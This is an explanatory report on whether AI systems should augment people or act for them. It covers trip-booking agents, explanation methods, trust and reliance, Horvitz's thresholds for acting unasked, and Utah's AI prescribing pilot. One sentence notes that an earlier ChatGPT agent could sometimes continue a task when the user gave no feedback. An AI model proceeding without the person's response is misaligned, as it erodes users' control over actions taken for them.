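# Should AI systems augment people or act on their behalf? The choice in human-centred design

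## What does it mean for AI to augment a person or to act for one?

Human-centred AI is an approach to design that judges AI systems by how well they serve human abilities, control and goals. It draws on human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to build systems that suit them. For almost any product, designers who take this approach have to decide how much of a task to leave to the user. An AI system can help a person decide and act, or it can decide and act for them. For example, software can do either when someone wants to book a trip.

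### One trip, booked three ways

Suppose a woman in Chicago has to be in Lisbon for a four-day conference. She enters her dates on a travel site, and an AI system ranks the flights by price, length and her usual preferences. She reads the list, picks a flight and pays for it herself. A more autonomous system would search, choose one flight and one hotel, and show her the itinerary with a total, but buy nothing until she approved. An even more autonomous system would take the instruction "get me to the conference for under $1,400", choose the flight and hotel, pay with her card and send her the confirmation.

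The ranked list is an example of augmentation, a design in which AI supports a person who still makes the decision or does the task. The system that books and pays is an example of delegation, a design in which AI makes decisions or takes actions on a person's behalf. That system is also an AI agent, meaning software that plans and takes actions towards a goal a user has set. Once the traveller has named the goal, the software works out the steps (search, compare, fill in the passport details, pay) and looks for another route if a fare sells out halfway through.

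Automation is an older and broader term that covers any machine doing work a person would otherwise do. A standing order that pays the rent each month is automation without AI. The ranked list is heavily automated too, since no traveller could compare several thousand fares by hand, but she still chooses the flight. The amount of work a machine does therefore doesn't determine who decides, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has built a design framework on this distinction.

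| Step | AI ranks flights | AI proposes a booking | AI books and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and budget | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Search and compare fares | AI | AI | AI |
| Choose the flight | Traveller | AI, subject to her approval | AI |
| Commit the money | Traveller | Traveller authorises, AI pays | AI, within her budget |
| Catch a wrong date before it costs anything | Traveller | Traveller, if she reads the proposal | AI, or nobody |

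The proposal that waits for approval is hard to classify. Under the definitions above it counts as augmentation, because the traveller has the last word. But the software has picked one itinerary out of thousands, and she may never see the others. She is making the decision if she checks the dates and compares the price with another site, but if she taps "approve" on her way into a meeting, she has in effect delegated it. The ranked list has a weaker version of the same problem, since someone who always takes the top result is in effect leaving the choice to the software.

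Most products mix these arrangements. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration of Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2026. A Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar unprompted, and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. The software starts and completes the errand, while the person chooses the meal and authorises the purchase. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent was similarly mixed. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agent products, the user could take over a task and hand it back, and had to step in at certain points such as the checkout. If the agent asked for feedback and the user gave none, it could in some cases continue anyway.

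The terms "augment" and "act for" are therefore more useful when applied to the steps of a task than to a whole product. A travel assistant can search on the user's behalf, help them choose a hotel and leave the payment to them.

### Where the idea of augmentation came from

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea to two texts of the early 1960s, written before any AI system could have put it into practice. J.C.R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for a decision. Licklider wanted computers to help frame problems as well as solve them. Douglas Engelbart's report "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) treated the person as part of a system that also included language, tools, working methods and training, and argued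 for developing all of these together. His programme led to a famous public demonstration in 1968 of the computer mouse, hypertext and real-time text editing. Tong reads the two texts as the start of a long disagreement over whether a computer should be a teammate (Licklider) or a tool (Engelbart). The contrast is useful but slightly overstated. Tong calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal", yet Licklider left the goals and the final evaluation to people, and Engelbart would have found little to object to in that.

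### Why the choice is now a practical one

For most of the time since then, ordinary users had little chance to delegate anything open-ended to a computer. That changed in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. According to Revell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, it can send emails, book travel, make payments and sell a car on its own, among other things. OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Travel is also an advertised use, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The company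 credited cheaper computation. By its own measure, one of its newer models handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model that Dots started with.

These agents cannot yet spend money without the user's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment system, at first only for subscribers to the more expensive plan in the United States, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The agent booking the traveller's trip would therefore have to stop for her approval. Steele quotes the company as expecting users in time "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, category or period that they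 set beforehand. The traveller would then decide on a rule that also covers purchases she has not thought of, rather than on a particular flight at a particular price.

Dots already have some rules of this kind. Keverenge notes that users can write instructions that block certain actions or require approval for them, that unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and that users always do sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, themselves.

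Other businesses can also limit what an agent does for someone. Whether the woman in Chicago can delegate her booking depends partly on which airlines fly to Lisbon and whether they accept agents. On 11 November United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Amazon had already moved to block Muse from shopping on its site, Steele adds.

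### Two meanings of "agent"

Dots also show how the word "agent" can mislead. OpenAI presents them as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. In research on human-computer interaction, "agent" often means a virtual agent, which is an on-screen character or a voice that presents information and talks with the user. It may take no action. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for chatbots, smart speakers and animated conversational characters, which were the subject of 6 of the 23 studies reviewed. An AI agent, by contrast, may have no face or voice and may work in a browser window that nobody is watching.

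A Dot is both kinds of agent, so research on either seems to apply to it, and a reader can easily apply a result about one kind to the other. Bach and colleagues found that people trust virtual agents more when the agents smile, show an interest in the user and speak at a lower pitch, among other features. None of these affects whether the software will book the right flight. Below, "AI agent" always means software that acts, and "virtual agent" means a character or voice, including the characters researchers have used to deliver explanations.

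### What counts as an explanation

A person who keeps the decision needs a way to judge what the AI system offers. Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, distinguish two strategies. Developers can use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a set of if-then rules, though such models usually perform worse on complex problems. Or they can keep a complex model and explain its outputs afterwards, for instance by varying the inputs slightly and observing how the output changes.

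A feature-importance explanation is a common product of the latter strategy. Take an invented example. A bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank lends at 70% or above. The average applicant scores 80%. This applicant scores 62%, and the explanation divides the gap of 18 points among the facts on the form:

- high debt relative to income: minus 14 points
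- a missed card payment last year: minus 9 points
- six years in the same job: plus 5 points

To get figures like these, the software can replace the applicant's debt with a typical amount, leave everything else as it was, run the model again and record the change. But if a missed payment counts for more when debts are high, the effects measured one at a time will not add up to the whole gap. One widely used family of methods deals with this by replacing the facts one after another, in many different orders, and averaging each fact's effect. These averages, called Shapley values after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, do add up to the whole gap.

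The list could give a loan officer a specific reason to overrule the refusal, for instance if she knows that the missed payment was the card company's mistake. But the figures describe only how the model reached 62%. They are not evidence that 62% is correct or that this applicant would become a safer borrower by paying off some debt. Raees and colleagues add that users without technical training still find such explanations very hard to understand.

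### Trust and reliance

Tong quotes the US defence research agency DARPA, whose definition of explainable AI (XAI) includes the aim that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that merely made people trust a bad model more would harm them.

Trust here means a person's belief that a system will serve them well. Engineers and psychologists most often start from the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's "Trust in Automation" (2004), which describes trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, people form this attitude from information about the agent's performance, process and purpose. For the traveller, these would be whether the booking system has found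 good fares before, how it compares them, and whether the company built it to save her money or to earn commission from hotels. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust can also be more or less specific, so the traveller might sensibly trust the system to find fares but distrust it on visa rules.

Reliance is what a person does with AI advice or action. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other things affect it too. An employee may follow a system she distrusts because her manager insists or because she is short of time. A keen traveller may trust a booking agent and still choose her own flights because she enjoys it. Lee and See distinguished trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, for this reason, but not everyone has followed them. Of the 23 studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, only seven defined trust. Two of those used Lee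 and See's definition, and four used one by the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues, which puts trust closer to behaviour than a belief would be. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Thirteen of the studies in the review by Bach and colleagues used surveys alone, and three more combined them with interviews or focus groups. In a typical example, the psychologist Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, respondents rate 19 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements cover the system's reliability, how well the respondent understands and can predict it, its developers' intentions, familiarity with similar systems, the respondent's general readiness to trust machines, and trust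 in this system directly. The last group includes the statement that the respondent can rely on the system. Respondents who agree with it are reporting a belief, and even those who strongly agree can still ignore the system's recommendations.

To measure reliance, experimenters have to watch what people do. In a common design, the participant first answers alone, then sees the AI system's advice, then gives a final answer. A switch towards the advice is better evidence that the advice had an effect than agreement alone, because a participant who agrees with the AI may already have thought the same thing. The experimenter also needs to know the right answer in each case to identify over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong), under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right) and appropriate reliance (following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong).

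Counting how often people follow an AI system's advice is not enough to tell whether they improve on its decisions. In an invented example, two loan officers each judge the same 100 past loans, with outcomes that the experimenter knows, and the AI system is right about 80 of them. Both officers follow it 75 times, and they might well give it the same score on a questionnaire. Officer A follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, while Officer B follows 60 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Each case is a plain yes or no, so overruling a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. A therefore gets 85 cases right, 5 more than the system alone, and B gets 65, which is 15 fewer.

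This way of measuring suits augmentation better than delegation. The loan officer makes 100 judgements, and the experimenter can score each one. A traveller who lets an agent book within a budget makes one judgement at the start about a whole class of purchases. She may never learn that a better flight was available, and for many trips nobody could say for certain which flight was right.

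## When should software act without being asked?

The traveller bound for Lisbon tells the software what she wants before it does anything. Some software starts without a request, as a Dot does when it suggests dinner to someone working late. Such software has to act on a guess about what the person wants, and a wrong guess wastes at least a moment of their attention. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, debated the merits of such software at two conferences in early 1997. Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to calculate when software should act without being asked, and researchers who design AI agents still build on his method.

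### The 1997 debate

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and can see and undo each result at once. Dragging a file into the trash is an example. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (Shneiderman, 1997), he set out three principles. The objects and actions that matter stay on the screen. People point at things or press labelled buttons, so they don't have to learn a command language. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately. He argued that people who work this way can predict what the computer will do and therefore take responsibility for the result.

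Excerpts from the two debates appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman began with FilmFinder, a program that showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users could move a slider to remove films that were too long, and once fewer than 25 dots remained, their titles appeared. His best argument against agents came from a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted their ages against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken far longer. The display also showed odd lines of dots, which the researchers at first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent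 to anticipate every such pattern that people notice at a glance. The argument is weaker today, because a current AI model can look for anomalies that nobody has described in advance.

Maes argued that people would soon have no choice but to delegate tasks to software. Twenty years earlier, she said, a typical computer held only what its trained user had put there. Now computers gave mostly untrained people access to the web, which changed constantly and had no overall structure. People also had more and more to keep track of. She expected them to hand work to software, as overloaded managers do to assistants, and the software would learn their interests, take the initiative and keep running while they did other things.

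Maes's laboratory had built several such agents. Letizia watched what a person read on the web and looked ahead for pages they might like, so it could point a scuba diver browsing an entertainment site to that site's pages on diving in Florida. Kasbah traded for its users. Someone could give it two months to sell a U2 album, starting at $12, accepting no less than $9, and holding out on price until near the deadline. It then negotiated with buyers or their agents. About 200 people had tried it. Maes argued that a better interface would not remove the need for this kind of help, because there are tasks people don't want to do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the repair to a mechanic.

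Shneiderman replied that he had looked for the agents on Firefly, the entertainment recommendation site Maes had co-founded, and found only a pleasant direct-manipulation interface where people clicked on their choices. Maes answered that the agent was there, recommending things and alerting users to changes, and that it didn't need a face. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted that adaptive algorithms could be useful out of sight, much as an engine-control computer adjusts to the temperature without changing how the accelerator pedal behaves.

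Maes also softened her position in the second debate, published as *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). In her written statement, she predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". In the transcript, however, she called the two approaches complementary and agreed that users must be able to understand, control and bypass an agent. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder to highlight films the user might enjoy. But she still thought Shneiderman had chosen convenient examples, with professional users and tidy databases. Someone choosing a film in the evening, she argued, may want to be a "couch potato" and take a suggestion.

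Maes and Shneiderman disagreed more about errors and who is responsible for them. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes did little harm, since it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. A wrong web page, she said, was "not a big deal". Shneiderman pointed to pilots and nuclear-plant operators, who tend to switch off automatic systems when they cannot predict what the systems will do. He also feared that talk of "autonomous agents" would encourage people to blame the computer. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw nothing special about agents in this respect.

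An accident with a camera illustrates the difficulty. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they spoke, a colleague was taking photographs with it, and almost all turned out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focuses on whatever is at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself (for not explaining this), the colleague and perhaps the manufacturer. Maes's answer works well for Kasbah, whose user chose the lowest price, but less well for software that starts a task unasked, because the user has given no instruction to be responsible for.

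### How LookOut decided whether to act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) cited the debate and proposed combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the system may take the next step. The paper listed twelve principles, most of them about coping with bad guesses. For example, software should consider how busy the user is, make its help easy to dismiss, and, when unsure, do less but do it correctly.

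His demonstration was LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. Suppose a colleague writes on Monday, "Can we grab lunch tomorrow to go over the budget?"

1. When the user opens the message, a text classifier estimates the probability that they will want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.
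2. LookOut compares this probability with two thresholds. Below the lower one it does nothing, between the two it asks whether the user wants help, and above the higher one it goes ahead.
3. It allows time for reading before it offers anything. Horvitz had measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off.
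4. If it goes ahead, it works out the date from the day the colleague wrote. "Tomorrow" therefore means Tuesday, even if the user opens the message on Tuesday morning. It then opens the calendar and fills in a lunch appointment. If the message had said only "next week", it would have displayed that week and left the user to pick a time.
5. The user corrects the appointment and saves it, or closes it.

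LookOut also kept learning from its users' behaviour. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. Users could also switch to a manual mode, in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon.

Even when LookOut "acted", it only drafted an appointment for the user to check and save. In this report's terms, this is augmentation, with the clerical work delegated. It is hard to say how much the program helped, because Horvitz reported studies of timing but no comparison of people scheduling meetings with and without it. Shneiderman had begged designers of agents to run that sort of test.

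### Where the threshold comes from

Horvitz's rule for choosing between action and inaction compares the expected value of each. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The figures here are invented:

| | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
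|---|---|---|
| Software creates it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Software does nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In this table, when the user wants the appointment, creating it is better than doing nothing by a benefit B = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. When the user doesn't want it, creating it is worse than doing nothing by a loss L = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

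pB > (1 − p)L

Expanding the right-hand side gives pB > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and so p > L/(L + B). The threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, is therefore:

p* = L/(L + B)

With L = 0.6 and B = 0.4, p* is 0.6, so the software should create the appointment only if it estimates a more than 60% chance that the user wants one.

Now suppose the designer adds an undo button, so that removing an unwanted appointment takes one click. L falls to 0.1, and p* falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The software should then act even on guesses that are usually wrong. If it acts on 100 messages, each with a 25% chance of being right, it will be right about 25 times, for a total gain of 10, and wrong about 75 times, for a total loss of 7.5. Reversible actions were central to Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation, and by this calculation they also let Maes's agents act on less certain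 guesses.

That only works if the user notices the mistake and the undo button reverses it. A user can delete a draft appointment, but can't unsend an invitation that twelve colleagues have read or get back the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. The calculation also holds only if the seventy-fifth unwanted appointment is no more annoying than the first.

L and B also change with the situation. An interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises L and the threshold. When someone is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, which raises B and lowers the threshold. Horvitz noted that a larger screen could lower L, because an unwanted window would cover less of what the user was looking at.

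### When is it better to ask?

The software's third option is to ask the user. If answering takes attention worth 0.05 to the user, whether or not they want the appointment, and the software then does as they say, asking is worth 0.95 in both columns of the table.

Asking is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit, p × 0.4, is more than the 0.05 lost to the interruption, which happens when p exceeds 12.5%. Acting is better than asking only when the expected harm of an unwanted appointment, (1 − p) × 0.6, is less than 0.05, which happens when p exceeds about 92%. Between the two figures, LookOut should ask.

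An undo button narrows this range a good deal. With L at 0.1, acting becomes better than asking when p is above 50%, so the software should ask only when p is between 12.5% and 50%. If the annoyance of being asked rose to 0.08, the range would disappear, and the software should act when p is above 20% and stay silent below that. Asking is most useful when the software is unsure, a mistake would do a lot of harm and the question would annoy the user little. An approval request before a large purchase usually meets these conditions, but a pop-up that asks whether to correct a typing error doesn't.

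The earlier dispute was partly about how much a system's questions disrupt people. Shneiderman had warned in his 1997 paper that even a system that consulted people before changing anything could break their concentration and annoy them. Horvitz tried to limit the disruption. In one of LookOut's modes, a virtual agent appeared on the screen and asked its question aloud. If the user said "go away", it nodded and vanished. If the user ignored it, it made an apologetic gesture and left, though it stayed longer if the user said "hmm".

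### What designers rarely know

The formula is simple, but designers seldom have the numbers it requires. The first is p. A classifier's estimate of 70% is useful only if the user wants help in about 70% of such cases. Past behaviour may not show what users wanted, since people sometimes open a calendar for reasons unrelated to the email they have just read. They may also need help but not want it at that moment. *PRISM* (2026), a design for proactive agents, therefore estimates both the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept it. Its example is a programmer who is in the middle of a delicate configuration change when an automatic test fails. If the programmer seems less likely to need help, the software requires a higher probability of acceptance before it intervenes. When a case is close to the threshold, the software uses more computation to assess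 it again.

The values of L and B are even harder to estimate. LookOut came with default values and let users enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. But few people could rate the harm of an unwanted appointment on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who set a threshold are still making that judgement implicitly. Choosing 60% implies that an unwanted action does one and a half times as much harm as a wanted one does good.

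Some of the harm also comes later, through lost trust. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people's reactions to scenarios in which an agent helped without being asked. The agent could prepare material quietly, suggest something or carry it out, and people differed in how far they wanted it to go with each task. After the agent misjudged this once, their trust fell sharply, even when the work was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the agent went back to doing what they preferred. People were responding to scenarios, so the results may not predict how they would treat an agent that handled their own affairs. Still, the results show that the four-outcome table leaves out the case where a person wants the result but doesn't want the software to produce it without permission.

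Timing also affected participants' answers. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it if the agent worked while they slept, even when they would have to correct the output. Oh and colleagues then tested 23 combinations of AI models and supporting software in simulations lasting seven to ten days. Even the strongest agents struggled to put work off until a better time. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with good timing (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and with going as far as the user wanted (0.34). Designers therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be better at judging when to act or how far to go.

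Even with better numbers, the formula could justify acting without permission. If the benefit of an action is nine times the possible loss, p* is only 10%, so a shopping agent could spend someone's money on a bargain based on a one-in-ten guess. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's method to current AI agents, treats permission as a separate condition that no benefit can outweigh. An agent that is unsure whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act. The paper also separates "assist", offering a draft or suggestion that the person can reject, from "act", using tools or committing resources. By that standard, LookOut mostly assisted. The distinction matters more for an agent that can send email and pay bills than it did for a program that filled in calendar entries.

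### The debate in 2026

The organisers of UIST, a conference on user interfaces, think neither side won, and they scheduled a new debate between Maes and Shneiderman for 4 November 2026. Their announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, notes that direct manipulation became the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, while Maes's agents spread under other names, such as recommender systems. That seems a fair account of the first 25 years. But Firefly's successors mostly make suggestions, and Kasbah, which could close a deal, had few successors until the agents of 2026.

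Shneiderman has remained wary of delegation. In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he granted that both views have value but called it "dangerous" to start from machine autonomy, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among his examples. He wanted more automation and more human control together, and has developed this idea into a two-dimensional framework.

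He applied this view to chatbots on 23 March 2026, in a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information. Shah and White (2026), in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*, quote his description of generative AI as "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed". He called for "supertools" that extend people's abilities and leave them in control. The abstract in CHIIR's *Keynote Speakers* gives existing examples of such control, including Google Scholar's option to limit a search to certain years.

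A week later he described his proposal in more detail to a mailing list, in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026). People would still begin by typing a request in ordinary language, but a panel of buttons, sliders and check boxes beside the chat box would show them what else they could ask for. AI would set the defaults and make recommendations. The panel relies on people recognising options more easily than they recall them. He writes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but most users never ask for one because they don't know about them. In the Lisbon case, a panel might include a check box for refundable fares, which the traveller might not have thought to mention. He had also recommended control panels as an alternative to agents in 1997, when there was no chat box to combine them with.

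One experiment gives the idea some support. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, most of them data journalists, to build interactive maps. One of the three tools had both direct controls and a box for written instructions to an AI model. With that tool, participants made only 6.14% of their edits by writing instructions. Seeing the controls gave them ideas for what to do next, and working in small steps made each result easier to check. They wrote instructions mainly to repeat an edit many times or when they couldn't find the right control. But participants were working towards a fixed target map, and the researchers did not set out to find which method was better. People with only a vague idea of what they want might use the controls and written instructions differently.

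A panel also helps only if somebody looks at it, so it does little for a person who has delegated a task so they could stop thinking about it. Ryen White of Microsoft, who co-chaired the conference, wrote to Shneiderman afterwards that he found questions of control especially interesting now that AI can take on long and complex tasks.

Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, the other co-chair, had a different reservation. Before the conference, Shneiderman had written to him that only people have goals and intentions, that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" obscures this. Shah agreed that computers lack goals and intentions, but thought "just a tool" might understate what is at stake. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he replied. He thought AI systems do reshape this, and that they also weaken people's motivation to learn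 and blur who is accountable for the knowledge the systems produce. He attributed these effects to deploying the systems as if they had agency of their own.

Shah gives no measurements in his letter, but his objection applies to Horvitz's method as well as to Shneiderman's wording. The method counts a benefit when software supplies an answer someone wants, but no loss if that person comes away believing they understand a subject after reading only a summary of it. To find out whether a different design would do better, Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window".

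## Do automation and human control trade off?

Shneiderman's control panel follows from a broader claim that software can do more of the work while people gain control over it. Engineers have usually assumed the opposite, and on the scale most of them learned, each step towards automation reduces the person's control. Four frameworks published between 1978 and 2025 relate automation to control in different ways, and the differences are easiest to see when all four describe the same system.

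### An AI system that prescribes

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which go on the skin. The pilot lasts a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Doctors supervise it in three stages, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

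- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Utah already let another company's AI system renew nearly 200 common medications. Alongside the acne pilot, it added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot is the best test case because the software does much the same work throughout, while the doctors do less with each stage.

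### Ten levels on one scale

The oldest of the four frameworks comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could operate a vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance, and how much of that work a computer could do. They ranked the possibilities in ten levels. Engineers mostly know the list from a paper that Thomas Sheridan wrote with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. In paraphrase, with the Utah pilot added:

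| Level | What the computer does | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | First 100 patients |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Up to the 500th patient |
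| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Later patients (roughly) |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

After the hundredth patient, Utah's system moves from level 5 to level 7 on the scale. A doctor can stop a bad prescription at level 5, but at level 7 she can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. Utah skipped level 6, where the system might hold each prescription for two hours and release it unless a doctor objected. That would save doctors some time, but prescriptions would also go out when a doctor was too busy to review them.

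The list works less well for the third stage, in which doctors see only some cases. It also assumes that there is one human, but the pilot involves at least two, the doctor and the patient. For the patient, the system never gets past level 4, because at every stage it suggests a treatment and she decides whether to use it.

The 1978 report recommended adding modest computer aids to remotely operated vehicles and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to people, because reliable autonomous robots did not exist. This advice was more cautious than the list may suggest, since the list is easily read as a ladder with full automation as the goal.

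### A separate level for each part of the job

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also changed how designers could use the scale. They divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that each could have its own level of automation. The last column below is an invented alternative to the Utah pilot:

| Function | Pilot, first 100 patients | Pilot, after 500 patients | AI prepares, doctor prescribes |
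|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | AI | AI | AI |
| Analyse it | AI | AI | AI |
| Choose a treatment | AI, subject to a doctor's approval | AI | Doctor |
| Issue the prescription | AI, once a doctor approves | AI | Doctor |

In the invented version, the software asks the patient about her symptoms, compares her answers with the medical guidance and highlights anything that would make a treatment risky. The doctor then reads the summary, picks a cream and signs the prescription. Collecting and analysing the information are almost fully automated, but choosing and prescribing the treatment are not automated at all, so no single automation score from 1 to 10 would describe the system well.

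The four settings still affect each other. If the software never asks whether the patient is pregnant, the doctor may choose a treatment she would otherwise have avoided. She has complete control over the choice but knows only what the software has collected. A designer who wants her to make a real decision therefore has to give her some control over the earlier functions too, for example by letting her read the patient's own words or ask another question.

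*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) supports setting the level of automation separately for each function. In its experiment, 30 people did a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it and sometimes failed. In normal conditions, people gained most when the computer carried out the actions. But when it failed, people recovered worse if they had stopped carrying out the actions themselves. People and the computer also did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

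### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, called the ten-level list "mind-limiting" and admitted that he had used the same one-dimensional picture himself. He thought the four functions refined the list but kept its underlying message, "that the goal is full automation/autonomy". That seems unfair, because the four-function model lets a designer automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person. His criticism of how people had used the list was stronger. He quoted Sheridan's remark, from 2000, that the published levels had "been taken more seriously than were expected", and pointed out that the standard levels for self-driving cars repeated the pattern.

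His alternative is a chart with two axes, one for how much the computer automates and one for how much control people have. His examples include four designs for a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for several minutes. | Digital camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices. |
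| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | Airbag, pacemaker. Software chooses each dose from sensor readings and the time of day. |

Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. His clearest example is the phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus, corrects for shaky hands and adjusts for difficult light. The user previews the picture, zooms, chooses a mode, presses the button and edits the result. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person's face on the screen, which would have prevented the blurred photographs from the 1997 debate.

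The camera combines automation and human control so well partly because the person and the software control different things. The camera sets the aperture, which the photographer has little interest in choosing, while she decides whom to photograph. Mistakes also matter little, because she sees them at once and can take another picture. A prescription is different in both respects. The AI system makes the choice the doctor would otherwise have made, and since acne creams usually take weeks to work, the doctor can't quickly find out whether it was a good one.

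He does not want every system in the top right of the graph, where automation and human control are both high. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves. He also marks a danger zone at the far end of each axis. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS relied on one sensor, and its designers believed the software could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and the pilots had no training in overriding it.

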